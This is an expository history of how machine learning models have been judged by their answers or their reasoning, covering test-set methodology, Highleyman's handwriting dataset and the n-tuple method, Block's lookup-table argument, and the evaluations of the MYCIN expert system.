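# Right Answers or Right Reasons: How Machine Learning Models Have Been Judged, 1950 to 2026

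## What it means to judge a model by its answers or by its reasons

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a reply. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the model's rules by adjusting the program until its outputs on a set of examples come close to the ones people want. Someone then has to decide whether the model is good enough to use.

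There are two broad ways to judge a model. One is to count how many of its answers match the expected answers. This measures output correctness, and the score does not depend on how the answers were produced. The other is to examine how the model gets from input to output and ask whether a sensible person would rely on that process. Counting matches is more common in practice. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe scoring and ranking models by their predictions as the field's central evaluation strategy.

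### Training, testing and accuracy

In supervised learning, the most common kind of training, every example comes with its right answer. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of neural networks for *Nature*, explain it with a system that sorts pictures into houses, cars, people and pets. People first collect a large set of pictures and label each one. The model takes in a picture and produces a score for each category. The right category should have the highest score, but this is unlikely before training. A formula measures the error, which is the distance between the model's scores and the scores people wanted, and the training procedure changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce it. LeCun and colleagues compare the weights to knobs, and a typical system in 2015 might have had hundreds of millions of them. For each knob, the procedure works out how the error would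 change if the knob were turned up slightly, then turns it in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over small batches of pictures until the average error stops falling, without anyone choosing what a particular weight should stand for.

A low error on the training pictures proves little, since a model with enough weights could in effect memorize the answers. Practitioners therefore set aside some examples, called the held-out test set, and use them only to score the finished model. Bill Highleyman had outlined much of this arrangement by 1959, in a thesis on handwritten characters. The usual procedure, described in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), is to fit a model to the training data, predict the labels of the test set, and count the wrong predictions. If the model gets 80 of 1,000 test pictures wrong, its accuracy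 is 92%.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the same calculation in a general form. Call the model f, and let the test set hold n pairs of an input x and an expected answer y. A scoring rule ℓ turns each comparison of answer and expected answer into a number, and the error is the average of those numbers:

error(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

For accuracy, ℓ is 0 when the two answers match and 1 when they differ, and the accuracy is one minus the error. The formula uses only the model's output, f(x), so two models with the same outputs on the test set get the same score, even if they work differently inside.

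People want to know how the model will do on new cases. The test score is a good estimate of that under conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train it on them. Each test example must be an independent draw from the same population as the new cases, and there must be enough examples for the average score to be stable. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, but they often require a larger test set.

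A test set can easily lose its independence without any intent to cheat. In a teaching handout from the University of Cambridge, a hypothetical researcher with 1,000 items trains on 900 and tests on 100. An existing method scores 68% and the researcher's own scores 64%. The researcher changes a setting and gets 62%, carries on, and after eight experiments reaches 77% and reports it. With only 100 test items, luck typically moves a score in this range by four or five points, so the best of several attempts is likely to be a lucky one. Some of the gain may be real, but the test set can no longer show how much. According to the handout, researchers should ideally use the test data only once.

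### Three meanings of "reasoning"

Anyone who judges a model by its reasons has to say what "reasons" means, because people use the word for at least three things: the computation inside the model, an explanation of it given by a person or a program, and a justification that a person would accept.

A model's computation is the arithmetic that turns its input into its output. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can inspect all of its computation, but it is still very hard to follow. A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The British mathematician Alan Turing anticipated this difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent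 to predict the pupil's behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he said the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher can be ignorant of the mechanism because learning, as Turing described it, is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and the search can stop at any mechanism that produces such behaviour. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) lists this ignorance among the reasons learning methods were adopted slowly in the early decades of computer science.

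An explanation describes a model's computation in terms people can follow. A decision tree can serve as its own explanation, because it reaches an answer through a series of simple questions, each with a cut-off value. Bau gives the example of START, a tree for sorting emergency patients that ambulance crews can memorise and apply in seconds. Such a tree is called an interpretable model because a reader can carry out its computation by hand. A black box needs a separate method to explain it afterwards, and this post-hoc explanation may not match what the model did. The degree to which an explanation matches the computation is called faithfulness. Post-hoc explanation can work well. Bau describes how researchers in 1986 examined the weights of a network, tiny by later standards, that told symmetrical rows of pixels from unsymmetrical ones, and found in them a correct procedure that they could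 understand.

A justification is a ground that a competent person would accept for the answer. It belongs to the task and exists whether or not any machine uses it. It need not be a proof. Turing thought a learning machine's inferences need not "satisfy the most exacting logicians".

An explanation of a model's correct answer can be plausible but false. Suppose a model sorts photographs of wild animals into deer and foxes. It correctly labels one picture "deer" because of the trees behind the animal, but a separate explanation method attributes the label to the antlers. Antlers are a good reason to call an animal a deer, so any naturalist would accept this explanation, even though it misidentifies what produced the label.

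### Four combinations, and what accuracy leaves out

Reasoning is sound here if the computation rests on grounds that a person who knows the task would accept. A right or wrong answer can come from sound or unsound reasoning, which gives four combinations. The same invented photographs illustrate them.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "Deer", from the antlers and the shape of the body | "Deer", from the trees behind a deer |
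| **Wrong answer** | "Fox", from the outline of a young deer half hidden by fog | "Deer", from the trees behind a fox |

An accuracy score counts right answers, whether the model had good or bad grounds for them. It also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, which matters to whoever has to repair the model. A better camera might fix the error in the fog, while the error over the trees calls for different training pictures.

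The trees are a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers on the test data but has no lasting connection with the task. Researchers have since found many real shortcuts, but invented figures show the mechanism most clearly. Suppose a park service has two camera posts, one in a wood where most of the animals are deer and one beside a car park where most are foxes. In 95% of the photographs, the animal is the usual one for that location. The staff set aside 1,000 random photographs as a test set and train two models on the rest.

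Model A classifies each photo by the animal. It sometimes errs because of fog or a bad angle, but it is right 92% of the time wherever the camera is. Model B uses the background, answering "deer" when it shows trees and "fox" when it shows tarmac. It is right 95% of the time on the test set because 95% of those photos show a deer among trees or a fox on tarmac. The staff see 950 right answers against 920 and choose Model B. They then put up a camera in another wood, where deer and foxes are equally common. Model B labels every animal there a deer and is right half the time, while Model A is still right 92% of the time.

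A bigger test set from the same two posts would not have prevented the staff's mistake. It would only have made the 95% estimate more precise, because Model B is the better model at those posts. Its accuracy at any wooded or tarmac site equals the share of animals that fit the background, and Model A is more accurate wherever that share is below 92%. The test met all the conditions for estimating performance on more pictures of the same kind, but the staff applied its ranking to a different population. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that this step needs further assumptions, which the score does not supply. The staff could have avoided the mistake by testing the models at the new site. If they had found out that Model B used the background, they could also have predicted the failure before taking any new photographs.

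Tests rank models the wrong way round less often than the example might suggest, at least for one well-studied family of models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, looks back at ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the main benchmark (a shared task, dataset and scoring rule) for image models in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other datasets too. Researchers also built a deliberately different collection, ImageNot, from noisy web material. When they trained the main designs of the period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures, however, did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

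This is evidence against reading too much into Model B, but it applies only partly to the example. The ImageNot experiment compared designs after training them afresh on the new data, whereas the park service moved a finished model to a new place without retraining it. According to the essay, the rankings' stability also does not carry over to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models, where adding weak models can change the order at the top.

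### Identical outputs from different processes

Models A and B disagree about some photographs, so enough testing in enough places would distinguish them. Other programs are harder to work out from their outputs. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that, given one sixteen-digit number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number.

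In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could give the same output for every possible input, yet one could be intelligent and the other entirely unintelligent because of how they produce those outputs. He called this doctrine psychologism.

Block was arguing against a view that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block thought human judges were too easy to fool. ELIZA, a short program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychiatrist by matching keywords, so a sentence containing "father" drew a stock question about the user's father. Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore gave his opponents a better definition that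 did not depend on a judge, in which conversational intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

Then he described a machine that meets it. A person could type an enormous but finite number of strings of sentences in an hour, because English has a finite number of words. Some of these strings read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. A large and clever team would list all of these conversations, perhaps with the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, and store the list in the machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C, and the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. The replies stay sensible for the whole hour, and a longer list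 would work for a longer test.

This lookup table is intelligent by the definition. Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the team thought of every clever remark in advance. He compared it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but only relays each one's moves to the other. Block claimed only that some processes, including plain lookup, rule out intelligence. His argument does not require intelligent beings to work as humans do, and he was willing to call Martians with a quite different psychology intelligent.

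The main objection is that nobody could build the table, and Block himself calculated how large it would be. By one estimate, there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it. He added, more speculatively, that people are far from perfect in conversation, so a much smaller table combined with some of ELIZA's tricks might match them.

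The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a different point, drawing on the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. They held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially, so one could add to the definition that a system must give its sensible replies without such a search. This excludes the table, but it is a condition on the process inside, and Block could fairly say that anyone who adopts it has conceded his thesis. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its workings.

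Block's defence protects his point about the concept of intelligence, but it has little bearing on machines that anyone could make. The impossibility of the table is mildly reassuring to somebody judging an actual model, because a program that converses sensibly for an hour on any subject cannot be reading all its replies off a complete list. The program may still depend on bad cues, as Model B does without storing a single photograph. The table has to be huge only for open-ended conversation. A fixed test of 1,000 pictures needs just 1,000 entries, so a model can get a perfect score by lookup alone if the test pictures slip into its training data.

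## 1950 to 1968: learning programs and the first shared test data

Much of what people now call machine learning developed in pattern recognition, the field that tried to make machines sort things like handwritten letters into categories. The historian Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that before the 1980s researchers in this field rarely justified learning programs by the percentage of labels they got right, or did so only in passing.

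Part of the reason was practical. Each group had its own data and training method, and researchers knew that a percentage from one laboratory was a poor guide to how its program compared with another's. Many of them also wanted a machine that could cope with cases nobody had foreseen, an ability that a percentage does not measure. In 1955 Oliver Selfridge argued that context and experience decide what is significant in a pattern, so a program might rightly read the same mark as the letter O in one place and the number 0 in another. The physicist Donald MacKay had gone further in 1951. He thought that a machine able to form its own hypotheses would also develop preferences and prejudices, and on Mendon-Plasek's reading two such machines could learn different, perhaps complementary, things from the same data. Researchers who expected several good answers would have had little use for an answer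 key.

### Oettinger's two programs

Anthony Oettinger faced the problem of judging such a machine almost at once. Between his undergraduate and doctoral studies at Harvard, he spent a year at Cambridge writing programs for the EDSAC, the university's early electronic computer. His supervisor, Maurice Wilkes, introduced him to Turing's 1950 paper. In 1952 Oettinger published an article on two learning programs he had written.

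The shopping program answered only the question of which shop stocked a given article. Andrew and Kathleen Booth printed a very similar program in a textbook the next year, apparently borrowing it from Oettinger without credit. In their version, shops and goods are numbers in the computer's memory. The program searches the simulated shops for an article, records which shops stock it and which do not, and uses the record on later trips to go to the right shop. Anyone can check its answer by looking at whether the shop it names stocks the article. Oettinger argued that the program would pass a version of Turing's imitation game limited to this one question, but he also thought that needing such a limit showed how narrow the program was. Unless the computer broke down, the program did exactly what he had instructed it to do.

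Oettinger gave most of the article to a more general design, the response-learning program. It takes in one number as a stimulus and returns another as its response. A person then enters a third number to express approval or disapproval, and repeated approval turns a response into what he called a habit. A set of changing values determines which response a stimulus triggers. Random fluctuations in these values sometimes cause mistakes, which a trainer can use to teach the program something new. The values also decay, so the program slowly forgets and needs an ever stronger stimulus to respond. It can learn some habits without a trainer.

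Oettinger held that an observer could not adequately judge this second design by watching its outputs. There was no correct answer to mark it against until a trainer decided what to reward. Its behaviour was also a poor guide to its state. Even if it had answered 7 to the stimulus 3 twenty times running, a fluctuation might produce a different answer on the next trial, or the habit might already be fading. As Mendon-Plasek puts it, any pattern an observer saw had the status of an experimental result, which further trials could disprove but never prove. Oettinger therefore described the program "from the privileged point of view of the designer" and printed the equations that governed it.

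He could do so because the program was tiny and he had written all of it. The teacher Turing had imagined, largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine, would have had no equations to consult. Oettinger's understanding of the program also did not show that it was very good. It associated some numbers with other numbers, and by May 1952 he called his final draft "somewhat pessimistic" and admitted that he had hoped for better results.

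### Reading letters with pairs of photocells

By the end of the decade several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwritten letters and digits. This task comes with an answer key, because the person who wrote an A knows that it is an A. Bledsoe and Browning (1959), in *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, described one of the best-known attempts, made at the Sandia Corporation in Albuquerque. It became known as the n-tuple method, after the small groups of n light sensors on which it relies. With groups of two it works like this:

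1. A character falls on a grid of 150 photocells, ten by fifteen. The computer records each dark cell as 1 and each light cell as 0.
2. The computer has already joined the cells at random into 75 pairs. Every pair is in one of four states: 00, 01, 10 or 11.
3. The memory holds one row for each state of each pair, 300 rows in all. Each row has 36 places, one for every character the machine can name.
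4. To teach the machine an A, the operator shows it an A. The states of the 75 pairs pick out 75 rows, and the computer writes a 1 in the A place of each. Showing it more As, in other positions or other hands, adds more 1s.
5. To read an unknown character, the computer finds the 75 rows that the character picks out. It counts how many of them have a 1 in the A place, then does the same for B and for all the other characters. The highest count wins, and 75 is a perfect score. The computer breaks ties arbitrarily.

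The method works because the shape of a character rules out some states, which Bledsoe and Browning called forbidden states and considered central to the method. For example, a plain vertical stroke cannot darken two cells that lie far apart in the same row of the grid, so a machine that has seen only upright letter Is will have no 1 in the I place for state 11 (both dark) of that pair. An H can darken both cells with its crossbar, and when it does, the letter I loses a point.

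They also explained why the groups should be neither too small nor too large. With single cells (n = 1), the letter I, shown in different positions, soon darkens every cell at least once and leaves it light at least once. No cell state then rules out an I, and the memory fills with 1s that no longer distinguish anything. When they taught the machine five hand-printed alphabets together instead of one at a time, the average share of characters it read correctly fell from 56% to 46% with single cells but rose from 54% to 68% with pairs.

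At the other extreme, all 150 cells form one group. The number of storage places the method needs is

2ⁿ × (150 / n) × 36

which comes to 10,800 for pairs and to 36 × 2¹⁵⁰ for the single large group. Such a machine would recognize only images identical to ones it had already learned. It is Ned Block's lookup table applied to pictures, and just as impossible to build. Smaller groups give up the certainty of the table in return for a memory of practical size and the ability to read letters that the machine has never seen.

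Even in the laboratory that developed it, the method's accuracy depended heavily on what it read and whether it used context. In one test reported in the paper, the computer read the same hand-printed characters with five different random pairings and got between 77.2% and 80.1% right, with a mean of 78.4%. On separate handwritten script letters, the corresponding mean was 32%. Using context helped most. The computer added up the letter scores for each word in a list of 677 common short words and picked the word with the highest total, which raised the score for print to between 94% and 100%.

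### The same method on other people's handwriting

At Bell Labs, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky wanted to compare such methods before anyone paid to build a machine. Until then, methods had mostly been tested by their inventors. In 1959 the two men designed a scanner and had 50 people write out the 26 capital letters and the ten digits. The scanner turned each character into a 12-by-12 grid of black or white cells, and they stored the 1,800 characters on punch cards.

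They then programmed the n-tuple method themselves and ran it on these characters, and it got 19.6% of them right. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, contrast this with the 78.4% reported in the original paper as an example of what a shared dataset can expose. Random guessing among 36 characters would be right about 3% of the time, so the method had learned something, but it was too inaccurate to use for reading.

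The low score was considerably lower than Bledsoe had expected, according to Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), and he returned to the subject in *Further Results on the N-tuple Pattern Recognition Method* (1961). The 1959 paper offers reasons to expect trouble on such data. It lists highly variable characters among the method's weaknesses, because they can saturate the memory. It also reports that larger groups do better as the machine learns more examples, so a score also depends on the choice of n, the group size.

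Leonard Uhr, another pattern recognition researcher, objected in a letter on the same page as Bledsoe's. Highleyman and Kamentsky had compared the n-tuple method with one of their own, which *An Analog Method for Character Recognition* (Highleyman, 1961) describes. Their method stores an average of each character, a grid giving the probability of a mark in every cell, and assigns an unknown character to the average it matches best. In the title of his letter, Uhr called it a "possibly misleading conclusion" that one method was inferior to a second when he thought it was guaranteed to be superior. He believed the average-character program had learned from 50 examples of the alphabet. If these were the alphabets of the 50 writers, the program had already learned from every character its makers could test it on.

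### Forty writers for training and ten for testing

Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the punch cards at Sandia. Bledsoe trained his program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. Hardt and Recht think this may be the first time anyone split a dataset into training and test parts, and Orr and Kang call it the first documented case likely to be found. Highleyman's dissertation included the first formal study of such splits.

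Dividing the data by writer made the test harder. If Bledsoe had drawn test characters at random from all 1,800, the training data would have included other samples of the same people's handwriting. Instead, the machine had to read the handwriting of ten strangers, as a reading machine must in use. After some tuning, Bledsoe got about 40% right, twice what Highleyman and Kamentsky had reported and about half of the original 78.4%. If he chose his settings by their results on the ten test writers, even 40% somewhat overstated how well the machine would read new writers. Bledsoe blamed the small size of the collection and guessed that good performance might take 1,000 alphabets. Bledsoe and Bisson (1962), in *Improved Memory Matrices for the n-Tuple Pattern Recognition Method*, reported that changes to the method's learning phase made it more effective.

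Other groups adopted his split. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published a method in 1962 that used the dependence between neighbouring cells. Munson, Duda and Hart (1968), in *Experiments with Highleyman's Data*, ran the most extensive tests, at the Stanford Research Institute. They first tried nearest neighbour, a simple method that gives an unknown character the label of the stored character it most resembles. They then tried a more elaborate system, which ran 84 simple detectors for edges at different angles in different regions of the image and passed the results to a classifier related to the perceptron, an early kind of neural network. They also asked people to read the characters.

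| Reader | Share of characters right |
|---|---|
| n-tuple method, tuned (Bledsoe) | about 40% |
| Nearest neighbour (Munson and colleagues) | 52.5% |
| Neighbour dependence (Chow) | 58.3% |
| Edge detectors and classifier (Munson and colleagues) | 68.3% |
| People (Munson and colleagues) | 84.3% |

The test set had only 360 characters from ten writers, and Chow's program read 210 of them correctly. Chance alone would typically move such a score by two or three points, perhaps more, since one writer with unusual handwriting accounts for 36 characters. Even so, the edge detectors' ten-point lead is hard to attribute to chance. It suggested that preparing the image well was worth the effort, which comparing scores from private collections could not have shown so clearly.

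The human score may be the most informative of the five, because it shows how much of the difficulty lay in the data. People misread nearly one character in six. Some characters had probably lost too much detail on the 12-by-12 grid, and Munson and colleagues recommended at least 20 by 20. Others may have been misread for lack of context, as in Selfridge's example. The collection contained both the letter O and the number 0, with no surrounding word or sum to tell them apart, yet the answer key allowed only one label for each character. The Stanford system read 88% correctly when given only digits, but its makers judged their error rates "still far too high to be practical" and called for hundreds or even thousands of samples of each character. In another paper that year, Munson (1968) listed large files of known quality and the use of context to correct errors among the group's research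 aims.

In 1963 Highleyman offered a copy of his data, on cards, to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He complained that published work was often vague about the quality and sources of its data, and he thought his own might help as an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". He added that a formal standard should be "well thought out and certainly more complete than this data of mine". By then he had left pattern recognition. In posts quoted by the pseudonymous writer gwern, Recht says that Highleyman regarded the project as a failure because the computers of 1959 were inadequate for it.

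### How much the scores counted

Historians differ on how far researchers in these years judged programs by their outputs. Orr and Kang describe the circulation of Highleyman's data as the first of three steps by which machine learning became a competitive sport. The second was the scored research programs of DARPA, the American defence research agency, and the third was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations. They argue that the punch cards let separate groups check one another's claims for the first time. In their account, a community formed around the data, accuracy on it became an accepted stand-in for what a method could do, and methods gained legitimacy only through tests on these characters.

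Hardt and Recht also call the collection the first machine learning benchmark, but they say it had few immediate successors. They estimate that fewer than twenty copies ever existed. Few people used it, and even fewer remembered it by the late 1980s, when benchmarks became common practice. Splitting data was an old practice by then, and they argue that the novelty was a whole field using the same split datasets to rank its methods. They also explain the absence of benchmarks in the 1950s more simply than Mendon-Plasek does, saying that it seemed miraculous enough at the time if a program's errors fell during training on any nontrivial task.

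These accounts are mostly compatible because they explain different things. Orr and Kang show how a group of rivals came to need common data. Hardt and Recht separate the invention of a technique from its general adoption decades later. Mendon-Plasek explains why researchers who could count right answers put so little weight on the count. He disagrees with Orr and Kang on one point. He writes that researchers were painfully aware that percentages were a poor way to compare learning systems, whereas Orr and Kang write that scores on Highleyman's data were treated as matters of fact.

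The papers of the period show researchers both questioning test scores and relying on them. Bledsoe ran a new test rather than accept 19.6% as a fact about the n-tuple method, Uhr thought the Bell Labs conclusion possibly misleading, and the owner of the data called it incomplete. Uhr and Vossler, in *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*, counted Highleyman and Kamentsky's program among the most successful of its type, but still dismissed the way it reached its answers as "an unusually weak type of learning" because it merely accumulated probabilities about separate cells. But Bledsoe answered a bad score with a better one, and Chow and the Stanford group reported results that readers could compare with his. As late as 1969, Knoll, in *Experiments with "Characteristic Loci" for Recognition of Handprinted Characters*, tested a new method on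 what he called "the well-known Highleyman data".

Bledsoe and Browning fit both descriptions in a single paper. They tabulated percentages under the heading of progress, but they also wrote that a working reading machine would be "only a by-product" of a wider study of decision-making. They recommended their method above all for its generality. Mendon-Plasek therefore seems right about what many researchers said they wanted, but the claim that they seldom scored their programs would be too strong, at least in character recognition after 1959. The three cases he examines in detail date from 1950 to 1953, before there was any common data to score programs on. Orr and Kang's community did exist, but it consisted of a handful of laboratories, and its members continued to argue about what the scores meant.

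The practice of splitting data outlived the dataset, and in 2021 Recht was still asking whether anyone had kept a copy of the 1,800 characters. The practice survived partly through a pattern classification textbook that Duda and Hart published in 1973. They had worked on Highleyman's characters at Stanford, and Hardt and Recht still take their book as a model for their own. Duda and Hart's book warned students against the early mistake of "testing on the training data", and against the less obvious one of repeatedly refining a classifier after looking at its test results.

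## 1972 to 1984: MYCIN, a program that could explain its advice

In 1972, a group at Stanford University began writing MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules its makers have taken from specialists and written in by hand. It did not learn from examples, unlike the programs that pattern recognition researchers were then working out how to score. By the end it had about 450 rules and some 1,000 further facts in tables.

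MYCIN matters to the history of machine learning because it contrasts with programs like Bledsoe and Browning's reading machine. A doctor could read and dispute the sentences that made up MYCIN's knowledge, whereas the reading machine's knowledge was stored as 1s and 0s.

The team lacked the resources to try learning rules from patient data, as others later did for pneumonia. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a 1984 book on the project, describes how a specialist instead stated a rule, the team ran cases through the program, and the specialist corrected whichever rule had led to a bad conclusion. Checking the rules for logical gaps also helped, but the team concluded that running cases was the best test. They therefore relied heavily on the program's answers to judge its rules, even though the rules were readable.

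### A rule and the search that used it

Rule 545 appears in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, a record of a session about a real Stanford patient. In plain English it runs:

If
1. the infection is meningitis (an inflammation of the membranes around the brain),
2. no organisms were visible in the stained sample of spinal fluid,
3. the infection is bacterial,
4. the patient has not had neurosurgery,
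5. the patient is more than ten days old, and
6. the patient caught the infection in hospital,

then there is evidence for several bacteria, among them *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5) and a type of staphylococcus (0.3).

The numbers are certainty factors. The team asked its specialists how much more strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew that the conditions held. For evidence in favour of a conclusion h, the answer roughly corresponds to

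(P(h given the evidence) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

If a doctor thought *E. coli* 20% likely before learning the facts and 80% likely afterwards, the factor would be 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The team later admitted that its attempt to derive the factors from probability theory had failed, partly because the specialists had let the danger of leaving an organism untreated influence their numbers. When two members of the team varied the factors over a wide range, the program's decisions on a set of test cases hardly changed.

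MYCIN worked backwards through its rules, starting from what it had to find out. Its main goal was to choose a treatment, which depended on which organisms needed treating. The program looked up every rule with a conclusion about organisms, including Rule 545, and checked its conditions. Any condition not yet known became a new goal, with its own rules to look up. When only the doctor could supply a fact, the program printed a question. If the evidence for a condition scored below 0.2, the program skipped the rest of that rule, which spared the doctor some pointless questions.

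### WHY and HOW

The explanations began as a tool for finding faults in the program. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, who wrote much of the early program, added a command that displayed the LISP code for the rule under consideration. At the weekly meetings, the group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor.

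The patient in the typescript was a man of 34 with a headache and other neurological symptoms. After 34 questions, MYCIN asked whether he had caught his meningitis in hospital. The user typed WHY instead of answering. The program printed Rule 545, listing the five conditions it had already established and the one that depended on the answer. The user then typed HOW, followed by the number of one of the conditions, that the infection was bacterial. The program listed seven rules that had contributed to that conclusion, by number only, with a strength beside each, the last being 0.98. When the user asked how it had established that the patient was more than ten days old, the program cited the age entered at the start.

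A few questions later, MYCIN prompted the user to say whether the patient had burns. The user typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed a rule linking serious burns to the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. A second WHY brought up the rule one level above it, for choosing a treatment, which needed the list of likely organisms. The user then answered yes to the question about burns. MYCIN eventually recommended ampicillin and gentamicin to cover four bacteria. It reported support of 0.74 for *E. coli* from Rule 545, which is the rule's 0.75 multiplied by 0.98 to account for slight doubt over whether the infection was bacterial.

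WHY moves up the chain of rules towards the final goal, and HOW moves down towards the facts. MYCIN took these explanations from a record of the rules it had tried, so they were faithful but narrow. It needed extra machinery to explain why it had *not* considered an organism, because it had no record of rules it had never tried.

People can also see the premises of a readable rule and dispute them. Another rule in the typescript lowers the suspicion of one fungus for patients of certain races who have visited an area where a different fungus is common. Its printed justification is a claim about racial susceptibility, with a reference to a journal article. A doctor could look up the article and reject the rule. MYCIN stored the justification as text next to the rule but did not use it.

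### Asking specialists whether the advice was right

By 1973 the group had run MYCIN on about a hundred cases of bacteremia, an infection of the blood, and wanted better evidence than its own good impression of the program. It had no answer key like the one that came with Highleyman's characters. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 book, explains why the group did not judge the advice by the organism that eventually grew in the laboratory or by whether the patient recovered. Advice can be sound even if the infection turns out to come from a rare organism that no specialist would have suspected, and patients sometimes die on the best treatment or recover on the wrong one. The group therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with specialists, even where both turned out to be wrong.

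Shortliffe carried out the first study for his 1974 dissertation. Five Stanford specialists judged 15 cases. Each ran one case on the computer and read printouts of the other 14, which showed MYCIN's questions and its advice. They used a form to grade MYCIN's steps as well as its final answer. At several points they judged an intermediate conclusion: whether the patient needed treatment, whether an organism found in a sample was significant, and what the organism probably was. They also judged the choice of drugs and the performance as a whole. Their approval rate was just under 75%.

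A larger bacteremia study followed in the mid-1970s, with five judges from Stanford and five from elsewhere. They worked from the charts of 15 patients and received a small fee, though some took over a year to return their booklets. The group had improved the rules since 1974, but overall approval was again about 75%, well short of the 90% the group wanted before letting doctors use the program.

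The group could not tell how good a score of 75% was. The judges disagreed about the best treatment, and nobody had measured how often they would approve of one another's recommendations. They also knew they were judging a computer, and some of their comments were about computers in general. One doubted that a machine could have an adequate sense of how sick a patient was, since a doctor would have to see the patient to judge. If the judges held the program to a stricter standard than they would a colleague, it might score 75% and still be as good as the colleague.

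### The blinded study of meningitis

The next study, reported in full in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), addressed both problems by adding human competitors and hiding the source of each piece of advice. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, making sure to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read a summary of each case and wrote a prescription. They could use any textbook and take as long as they liked. MYCIN received the same summaries. The treatment the hospital had actually given was the tenth entry for each case.

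Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then received the ten prescriptions for each case in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one prescriber was a program. Each specialist wrote down his own treatment and marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

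| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable, out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
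| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, and the five specialists averaged 55.5%. It beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, on just ten cases, so the study does not show that it was better than a good specialist. *Major Lessons from This Work* makes the more careful claim that outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's own experts. The specialists' low scores also show that the 75% in the earlier studies was probably a respectable mark.

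The last column measures something closer to plain correctness, and the hospital's doctors did as well as MYCIN on it because they prescribed generously. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, but one drug or none would have been enough in six of these. The extra drugs would have improved their score on a measure that counted only missed organisms.

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalyzed the data in 1979 and found that two judges picked at random would disagree about four times in ten over whether a prescription was acceptable. In 15 of the 800 judgments, a judge had rejected a treatment identical to his own, perhaps because the dose differed, although the instructions said to ignore doses. Letsinger also scored the judges against one another, and four of the eight did better than MYCIN. The judges may have had an advantage, since they could have looked through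 the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

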